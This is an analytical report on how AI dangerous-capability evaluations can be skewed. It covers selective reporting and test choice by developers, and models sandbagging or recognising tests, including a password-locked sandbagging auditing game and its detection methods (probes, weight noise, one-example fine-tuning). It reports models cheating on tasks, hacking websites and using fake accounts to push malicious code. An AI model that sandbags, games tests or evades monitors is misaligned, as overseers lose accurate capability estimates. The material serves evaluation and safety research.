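A developer can lower a score most simply by putting little effort into bringing out the model's abilities. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5 to 71 percent with better software around it, so this effort can make a large difference. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's abilities, and it began tracking such gaps.

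The same review found that Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days late, having used the extra time to improve elicitation. The company then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. This shows that weak elicitation can occur at a developer that is trying to follow its own rules, and nothing in it suggests that anyone wanted low scores. An outsider who sees only a low score can't tell whether the model lacked the capability or the evaluators failed to elicit it. Someone who also had the prompts, the computing budget and full records of the model's work could often make a good guess.

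A developer can also influence the result by choosing which tests to run. Astra scored 100 percent on older software flaws and 39 percent on newer ones, so whether it crossed a 50 percent trigger would have depended on which test counted. Anthropic disclosed in its 2024 review that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy without first amending the policy. It considered the new tests better, and they may be. Outsiders normally don't see the tests that a developer tried and dropped.

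The timing of tests matters because a developer does not have to test every version of a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept a rule calling for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. A model estimated to have 3.8 times the effective compute of the last one assessed, with less than six months of other improvements, needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

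If that estimate were 10 percent too low, the true figure would be about 4.2, and the model should have had the full assessment. Anthropic made the estimate itself and described the method as an open research question. An uncertain estimate could therefore determine whether anyone carried out the more important assessment. Outsiders would see a new model released without a new capability report, and would have to take the company's word that it didn't need one.

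### Keeping the best of several scores

There is better evidence of how selective reporting can distort AI scores, but it comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million head-to-head comparisons of 243 models from the site. They found that it let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the same period.

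To see what a company could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. The 17-point difference was due to chance and was small, equivalent to winning about 52 percent of direct comparisons, but four other models ranked between the copies. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

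Keeping the higher score raises the expected result even if every version is equally good. For N versions with measured scores s₁ to s_N, the published score is

s_published = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_N)

and its average is higher than the average of a single score whenever chance affects the measurements. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they give its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. The experiment with identical copies is more convincing because it used the real site.

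Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they disclosed this. The study shows that Meta tested many versions and that the site allowed selective publication, but the researchers couldn't measure how much Meta's published score benefited because they couldn't see the scores of other companies' private versions.

A leaderboard rewards inflated scores, whereas a safety trigger rewards deflated ones. The same method works in reverse if the developer reports the lowest run. Suppose a model averages 65 on a test, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5, and the trigger is set at 60. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single run will fall below 60 about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of ten runs will do so is

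1 − 0.84^10 ≈ 0.82

so a developer that runs the test ten times can usually report a genuine score below the trigger. Nobody has shown that an AI company has done this with a dangerous-capability test. An outsider would see one plausible score and wouldn't know that nine others existed. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. A similar record of safety tests would expose this kind of selection, provided developers had to register each run before they knew its result.

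The study also found that Chatbot Arena didn't guarantee that the version of a model it ranked was the one the public could use. Similarly, a safety report that gives only a model's name doesn't show which version the developer tested.

### Training for the test

Developers can also train a model on material that resembles a test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena, keeping the total amount of training fixed. They measured how often each version won on ArenaHard, a set of questions whose results closely track the Arena's rankings. The win rate rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 49.9 percent when it made up 70 percent of the training data. Performance on other tasks improved little, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to this kind of test.

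A developer facing a safety trigger might be tempted to train the model to refuse or fail questions like those on the test. If that training removed the dangerous ability, the lower score would be accurate and welcome. But a model that has only learned to refuse familiar questions may still answer them when someone rephrases them or retrains it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy therefore called for tests on models without the safety training that could hide an ability. An outsider with the full records might notice many refusals, or a large gap between scores on old and newly written questions, neither of which is visible in the total score.

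The experiment with Arena data shows that training can greatly change a score without a matching change in performance on other tasks. It doesn't show that any developer has used training to lower a dangerous-capability score.

### Reading the evidence and rewriting the rule

A developer can influence the result when it interprets the scores. As a precaution, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had shown this, so the people responsible for the business also judged how much doubt was acceptable.

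In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it adopted a new policy that replaced this capability threshold with another. Anthropic's separate report on the model's sabotage risk gave outsiders some of its reasoning, but they couldn't see how evenly the people who reached the conclusion were split.

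A company can also change the requirement, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it narrowed its security standard shortly before applying it to Claude Opus 4. The standard protects a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves the company had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, and defined them as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An employee could therefore count as sophisticated because of their access, regardless of their skill at theft.

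Anthropic said the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. This was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft, and few employees were in a position to steal the weights. For models that could automate entry-level research, it said the main threat was sabotage by the model inside the company, which generally didn't depend on theft.

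The explanation about weapons is reasonable, but the one about research is less convincing, because a model that could do a junior researcher's job would also help a thief build more powerful models. In his later account, Karnofsky says people had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it covered technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers an unrealistic goal for the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably met the standard under the less demanding interpretation, even without its new limits on how quickly data could leave its systems. His account makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the difficulty of meeting the standard influenced the change as well as the level of danger.

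Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Outsiders could read the new wording, but they couldn't see how many employees the exclusion covered or whether the company had met the earlier standard. The public record shows that Anthropic relaxed a requirement shortly before applying it, but not that the company would otherwise have failed to comply.

Other edits loosened some commitments and tightened others. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a prompt for more testing, because it had decided that the level of ability it first had in mind didn't need such safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. But it also added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another for helping state weapons programmes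 in 2025. A company that only wanted to avoid triggers would have had little reason to add these thresholds.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen is a documented case of a manufacturer building its product to pass a regulator's test. It installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's history of the case, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

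EPA's routine checks had missed the problem. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) revealed it by using portable instruments to test three diesel cars on five routes in California, covering motorways, cities and hills. One car exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third generally met the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly roads.

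The two worst cars both passed the standard laboratory test. The dirtier one emitted 0.022 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory, about half the limit, but roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road. A cold engine could not explain the difference, because the researchers had warmed up the engines before the road tests. The laboratory test included a cold start, which normally increases emissions.

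Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or allege cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015), published by the researchers' university, later identified the two worst as Volkswagens. The company admitted to using defeat devices after EPA and California's regulator, CARB, demanded an explanation (CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The Justice Department said the company had lied to regulators and destroyed documents.

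An AI developer could in principle build an equivalent of Volkswagen's defeat device by training a model to recognise a dangerous-capability test and do badly on it. No published evidence shows that any developer has. If one did, outsiders would find it harder to make the kind of comparison that exposed Volkswagen. The laboratory and road tests measured the same gas in the same units, so Volkswagen had to explain a thirtyfold difference. If an outsider gets a much higher score from a model than its developer reported, the developer can reply that the outsider used better prompts or more computing power, and this may be true.

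The public version of a model may also have safeguards that hide its dangerous abilities, so an outsider's test could produce a low score even if the developer had understated what the model can do. Outside reviewers could avoid that problem if the developer or a law gave them deeper access. While a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders have no public version to test.

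## When the model itself underperforms on the test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may perform worse as a result. This can happen without anyone having trained the model to recognise tests, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised an emissions test. Price feeds don't have this problem, because although traders can push the price of ether up or down, the price doesn't respond to an oracle reading it. Deliberate underperformance on a test, whether by the model or by the people who run it, is called sandbagging.

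### Four explanations of a low score

Suppose a commitment takes effect when a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and a model gets 20. The model may lack the knowledge. It may have the knowledge but refuse to answer because its developer trained it to turn down dangerous requests. The evaluators may have used poor prompts or tools. Or the model may be sandbagging, deliberately getting 20 when it could have got 70 under the same conditions.

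Refusals are the easiest to identify, because they appear in the transcripts and evaluators can rerun the test on a version of the model without refusal training. Evaluators can detect poor elicitation when better software raises the score, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. But a new prompt might also raise a sandbagging model's score by removing the cue that triggered the underperformance. If nothing raises the score, the model may be incapable or may have sandbagged throughout. Evaluators who suspect sandbagging therefore need further evidence, such as worse performance when a task looks like a test, or a decision to fail in the model's written reasoning.

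It is hard to establish that a language model acted deliberately. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied something easier to verify, a model performing worse under certain conditions than it is capable of. They point out that this could happen by accident. Training meant to erase dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, and training a model not to refuse may leave it giving poor answers instead.

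A trigger based on a test score fails in the same way whether the model underperforms accidentally or deliberately, but the cause matters for what evaluators do next. A model that deliberately failed one test may have deliberately failed others, whereas a botched attempt to erase a model's knowledge of viruses gives little reason to doubt its hacking score.

Experiments published in 2024 showed that models could lower their performance to roughly that of a weaker system, and that they sometimes behaved differently when researchers tested them. Models therefore had many of the abilities that sandbagging requires, but the experiments did not show that any model had sandbagged unprompted in a real dangerous-capability evaluation.

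### Recognising a test

Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. In its automated behavioural audits, an investigator examines the model's internal activity during each conversation, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

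That omission matters a great deal for a capability score. If a is the share of tasks that the model recognises as tests, the measured score is

S = a × s₁ + (1 − a) × s₂

where s₁ is the model's score on the tasks it recognises and s₂ is its score on the rest. If a is 43 percent, s₂ is 70 and s₁ is 50, the measured score is about 61, nine points below what the model can do. If s₁ is also 70, the awareness has no effect on the score. Anthropic's 43 percent is compatible with either case, and the share could be quite different on capability tests. Comparing the two groups of tasks wouldn't be enough to measure the effect, since the tasks that look most like tests might also be the easiest. A better experiment would present the same tasks in more and less realistic settings.

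Without such measurements, competent evaluators can interpret the same improvement differently. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

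A model's written reasoning may not settle the matter either. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol verbalized less evaluation awareness, but the safety lab Apollo Research, quoted by Forkast, warned that this could mean either that the model was less aware or that its awareness was less visible to evaluators. Forkast prefers the second explanation because, at the same level of reasoning effort, the model reasoned about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor did. That is weak support, since a model can think about how someone will grade its work without concluding that it is in a safety test.

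### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues at AISI, working with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran the most thorough public trial of ways to catch sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the input contained a password. Each of these two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, which confirmed that the ability was still there. The other three models were benign, though the red team gave two of them odd habits that might raise suspicion.

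A blue team of similar size, which knew none of this, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. The blue team had 160 person-hours for a first phase without training the models, and another 80 for a second phase in which it could train them. To win, it had to assign a probability of at least 90 percent to each sandbagger and at most 50 percent to each benign model, and support its accusations with readable evidence.

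| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak, and it recommended Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, it was right about Cedar and Maple but wrongly cleared Oak. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the rules for winning led the team to exaggerate its probabilities, so the table shows the team's verdicts more reliably than its confidence.

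The blue team had done better in an earlier practice game against simpler models, catching one of two sandbagging models and accusing none of the benign ones. The final game was deliberately harsh. It is more like a dishonest developer trying to fool evaluators than like underperformance that arises by itself in training.

The false alarms would matter in practice because sandbagging may be rare. Suppose one model in 50 sandbags, and a method catches 90 percent of sandbaggers but also flags 20 percent of honest models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 18 sandbaggers and 196 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The experiment was too small to estimate these rates, with only ten models across both games and a single blue team.

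### Transcripts and comparisons

Evaluators can start by reading what a model wrote during a test, including any reasoning before its answers. People or other AI models look for implausible errors and signs that the model meant to fail. This assumes that deliberate failure leaves traces in the text. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts because the red team had trained Cedar to make the kinds of mistakes a weaker model makes.

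Two models that were not deliberately underperforming also came under suspicion. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that the blue team had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team expected a larger model to do better and found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Baobab scored 49.9 percent on science questions, and an AI reviewer thought this was so close to half that the model might have calibrated its score to avoid suspicion.

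Reading a model's reasoning may work better outside the game. The red team trained the underperformance directly into Cedar and Oak, so they had no plan to write down. A model without such training might have to work out when and how to fail, and might do so in writing. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably and reliably without specific training, though they offer no strong assurance of this. The method works only if the model reasons in words and those words reflect how it reached its answer.

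Evaluators can also predict a model's score from its results on related tasks, or from the scores of earlier and smaller models, and investigate if the actual score is lower. This assumes that abilities improve together and that the scores used for comparison reflect the models' full ability. The first assumption failed in tic-tac-toe, where Llama 3.1 8B won or drew 97 percent of its games and some much larger models did worse. An evaluator who used the small model as a baseline would have suspected the larger ones of holding back. Comparing scores across tasks also can't reveal a model that underperforms by a similar amount on all of them.

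The blue team based most of its first-phase verdicts on how models' scores changed with the prompt. It tried examples of correct answers and sixteen other instructions, expecting a sandbagging model to improve much more than an honest one. But irrelevant instructions, such as Bible verses, raised honest models' scores as much as prompts designed to help. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the team couldn't use the reference model to judge what counted as a normal improvement. The method succeeded once, when an 8-point improvement on hacking puzzles led the team to suspect Oak.

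### Looking inside the network

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To build one, the blue team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with true or false statements, and recorded the model's internal activity. The team then found the pattern that best separated honesty from dishonesty and looked for it during the tests. The method assumes that sandbagging resembles pretended dishonesty inside the network. It also requires a set of ordinary conversations in which the model behaves honestly, as a baseline.

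The probes gave consistently high readings on Cedar across many tests, which arguably makes them the best method of the first phase. Later analysis showed that the readings were lower when Cedar had its password, even after controlling for whether its answers were correct. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, and it had reason for caution, because Baobab and Oak overused double negatives, which also raised the readings. Maple's readings were high because the team's sample of ordinary conversations was small, and the problem disappeared when the researchers later used a larger, more varied one.

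The blue team discovered that Oak's probe didn't work at all when they told the model to underperform and the probe's reading didn't rise. An evaluator can run that check on any model before using a probe. If the probe fails, the evaluator has good reason to ignore a reassuring result from it, though a probe that passes may still miss sandbagging that nobody asked for.

After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. Some of the most active features in Cedar and Oak related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. The red team had made both of these sandbaggers from Llama 3.3 70B. But the original model's most active feature during the tests also related to refusal, specifically of an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing. A blue team could easily have mistaken that for evidence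 of sandbagging. The researchers still disagreed about whether the method would have helped.

They also tested a method that adds random noise to the model's weights. Noise usually makes an honest model worse. If the mechanism that causes underperformance is more fragile than the ability it suppresses, a little noise may disable the mechanism first, and the score will rise. Researchers measure this with an improvement ratio:

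ξ = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

A rise from 40 to 50 percent is a ratio of 1.25, about what Cedar reached on two of the tests. The average was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were performing well. Individual results varied by more than the gap between those averages, so one ratio is weak evidence about any one model. Choosing the highest of many noisy results also tends to push the ratio above 1 even for an honest model, just as keeping the best of several scores inflated results on Chatbot Arena. The ratio was typically about 2 in the researchers' earlier work with models they had simply instructed to underperform.

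### Training on one worked example

Further training was the blue team's most effective method. The team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem that the suspect model had struggled with. It then kept the version that improved most and compared its score with the original model's score. The reasoning is that a single example can't teach much, so a large improvement probably comes from an ability the model already had.

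This exposed Cedar, whose score on each test rose by roughly as much as it had been underperforming. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak with the hacking puzzles. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training had done more than remove the sandbagging, and the 35-point gain was a poor measure of how much Oak had been underperforming.

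Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team kept accusing it. The reference model gained 10 points on some reasoning questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100 percent. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

The example also had to come from a task on which the model underperformed. Training Cedar on one science transcript raised its score on hacking puzzles by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on hacking, so training it on other tasks didn't improve its hacking at all. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests cut refusals almost to zero, but scores on most tests fell too.

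If a model underperformed only on questions about weapons, evaluators couldn't count on harmless examples to recover the ability. They would need a correct worked example of the dangerous task, which is itself hazardous. For the most capable models, there may be no stronger model to write that example, so human experts would have to write it.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging rather than rely on detecting it. A safety commitment could likewise use the score after training, so that nobody would have to prove what caused the original score. An honest model's extra 10 points would then count towards the threshold. That is appropriate for a threshold based on what thieves could do with a stolen copy, since they could train it too, but too strict for one based on what customers can do through the developer's servers.

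The method also assumes that a model that underperforms for reasons of its own would respond to training as Cedar and Oak did. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model might be harder to restore than one with a password, and that it might perform well in training but still underperform elsewhere. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same original model, and every test had clear right answers. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct example to train on.

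### METR's assessment of GPT-5

When METR measured GPT-5's time horizon in the summer of 2025, it also had to judge whether the model could have done better. It had AI models review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of strategic underperformance, and asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither the measured capabilities nor the monitoring results were misleading.

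The review also caught GPT-5 cheating on many tasks. This is some evidence that the reasoning was informative, since it revealed conduct that OpenAI would presumably have preferred not to see. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning would reveal sandbagging, because a model that writes openly about a shortcut to a better score might still be able to do badly on purpose without writing anything about it.

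The checklist covers whether something in the model's training could have made its reasoning an unreliable guide, which no one can determine from transcripts alone. Only OpenAI knew enough to answer this, so METR's conclusion depended on the developer's report as well as its own measurement. Sato, a member of METR's staff, said that METR had redacted some of the checklist's details and wording from its published evaluation, along with some longer extracts of reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said the redactions did not affect the conclusions. Because of them, however, outsiders cannot see exactly what OpenAI had assured METR of.

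METR has continued to use both kinds of evidence. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire. It has also acknowledged that a model's reasoning might not show everything. Reviewing Anthropic's pilot risk report in October 2025, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities, though the second reason weakens as models become more capable.

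### Anthropic's argument about covert capabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues more broadly that Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal system called Model 2 are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. A model would need this kind of ability to sandbag without being detected.

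Much of the report depends on this claim, because Anthropic repeatedly treats not having observed serious misconduct as evidence that there is little to observe. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model is hiding something serious, and Anthropic's checks find nothing. If the checks would catch such a model 90 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 0.5 percent. If they would catch it only 20 percent of the time, the probability falls only to about 4 percent. The 20 percent figure is more realistic if the model has strong covert capabilities, and finding nothing would then be very weak evidence that the model is not hiding something serious.

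Anthropic supports the claim with tests of the abilities that concealment would require. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises the results as showing that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that these results are themselves test scores. A model that had the abilities and recognised the tests might deliberately do badly on them. Testing several abilities weakens this objection, since a model would have to underperform consistently on all of them, but the argument is still circular.

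Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice misconduct. He says that in one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of its records. Misconduct can thus go unnoticed without a model hiding it, because nobody has looked. This makes a clean record less reassuring even if the claim about covert capabilities is true.

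Anthropic concedes that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that they might change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks. It also accepts that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this is of little use here, since a model with strong covert capabilities could also write a misleading review. Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

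METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and say it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but it adds no new measurements of what the models can conceal. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues expected METR's future work with Anthropic to be on different terms.

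## Who evaluates, who pays and what they may publish

Five days before METR published that review, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would start working inside the company. Until then, outside evaluators had mostly seen what a developer chose to send them. An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to report a low score, but it also needs income and has a contract to keep, and either can affect what it reports.

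The table compares the main candidates. Accenture is a consulting company that Anthropic hired as an evaluator in September 2026.

| Reporter | Expertise | Access | Source of money | Right to publish | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Knows the model best | Nearly everything | The developer | Up to management | None over its employer |
| METR (nonprofit) | High, but few staff | By agreement, now employee-like at Anthropic | Donations, plus free use of models | By agreement, with redactions | None |
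| Accenture (commercial firm) | Business uses of AI, plus a specialist AI unit | By agreement | The developer | More limited than METR's | None beyond its contract |
| AISI (government institute) | High, especially in cybersecurity | Developers can decline | UK government | Publishes some results | Cannot compel a test |
| Court | Relies on expert witnesses | Can order disclosure | Public funds and the parties | Rulings are usually public | Binding orders |
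| Expert panel named in a contract | Depends on its members | Whatever the contract grants | The parties | Whatever the contract grants | Whatever the contract grants |

A government institute that doesn't need a developer's money may still need the developer's permission to test a model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. Three months later, a minister said in a written answer that AISI had a strong relationship with Anthropic and continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both statements can be true, but a safety rule that relied on AISI's report would have had no report on that model.

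Courts can demand evidence, question witnesses under oath and punish them for lying. But a court has to wait for somebody to sue or prosecute, usually after the model is in use, and its expert witnesses might come from the same few organisations that already test models. An expert panel could act sooner, but the one in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was to examine a capability only after OpenAI had declared it.

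### METR's pilot review in 2025

Anthropic and METR first tried a detailed outside review in the summer of 2025. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received the full text in August, along with an internal critique and some of the underlying data. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

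METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, as OpenAI had for GPT-5. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account broadly matched the company's. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute it had used.

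METR's questions did turn up an error. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence that an outside reviewer can improve an honest developer's work, but much weaker evidence that the process would catch a dishonest one. Anthropic supplied the documents, answered the questions and did the investigating, so a company that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer.

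A nondisclosure agreement also gave Anthropic the right to review the text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic asked for no changes. But an informal understanding offers an outside reviewer little protection if its conclusion would cost the company billions.

Later reviews were somewhat more thorough. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its February report, and to answers to more than two dozen questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed the same report's account of chemical and biological risks. It received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions over two months, though Anthropic could still veto or redact its review.

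Access of this kind can matter more than another round of tests. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through a remote connection. The model did too well for the results to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on background trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

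### Employee-like access

Under the October arrangement, six METR staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. 春夏冬 (2026) describes the terms in most detail, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. The team can watch training and see whether safeguards work, whereas earlier evaluators mostly examined a finished model.

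Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. It argues that architecture is rarely relevant to risk and that a leak would be damaging, since evaluators also work with its competitors. If architectural details become relevant, staff can share them with explicit approval.

春夏冬 explains that Anthropic distinguishes three levels of outside access. At the lowest, Anthropic decides what an evaluator sees and must approve publication. At the middle, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance, but they can say publicly whether they think a removal was justified. METR has the highest level, with employee-like access and similar publication rights. Other evaluators are still at earlier stages.

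Anthropic therefore can't veto METR's findings, but it decides whether information falls within a protected category. METR can tell the public how much access it had. If Anthropic stretched a category to cover something embarrassing, outsiders would learn of it only if METR objected, and METR couldn't reveal the information in dispute. The arrangement is still a clear improvement on 2025, since a company that can block a whole report can also hide that one was written.

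Deeper access can limit internal review. Anthropic requires the embedded team to be separated from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR already sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. These precautions make leaks less likely, but they also prevent most of METR's own experts from checking the embedded team's reasoning. Leaks are a real concern, since METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

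### Accenture and who pays

Anthropic's September agreement with Accenture covers attacks on models to find weaknesses, assessments of alignment and tests of safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in capacity for such work over five years. This is expected spending on the whole field, not a fee, and Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, a large sum for a nonprofit.

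Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It says the money should eventually come from a pool with several contributors or from government, and that it is paying because neither exists yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A firm of Accenture's size could survive losing the evaluation contract, but the people doing the evaluation may worry more about losing it. A harsh report could also damage a commercial relationship worth more than the evaluation itself.

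These facts raise doubts about whether Accenture meets Anthropic's own standard for evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture qualifies depends on how much dependence is too much, which Anthropic doesn't define.

### Other developers and the White House accord

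According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the September accord with the White House to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet a pledge worded this way by paying a consultancy to examine a few documents and approving everything the consultancy published.

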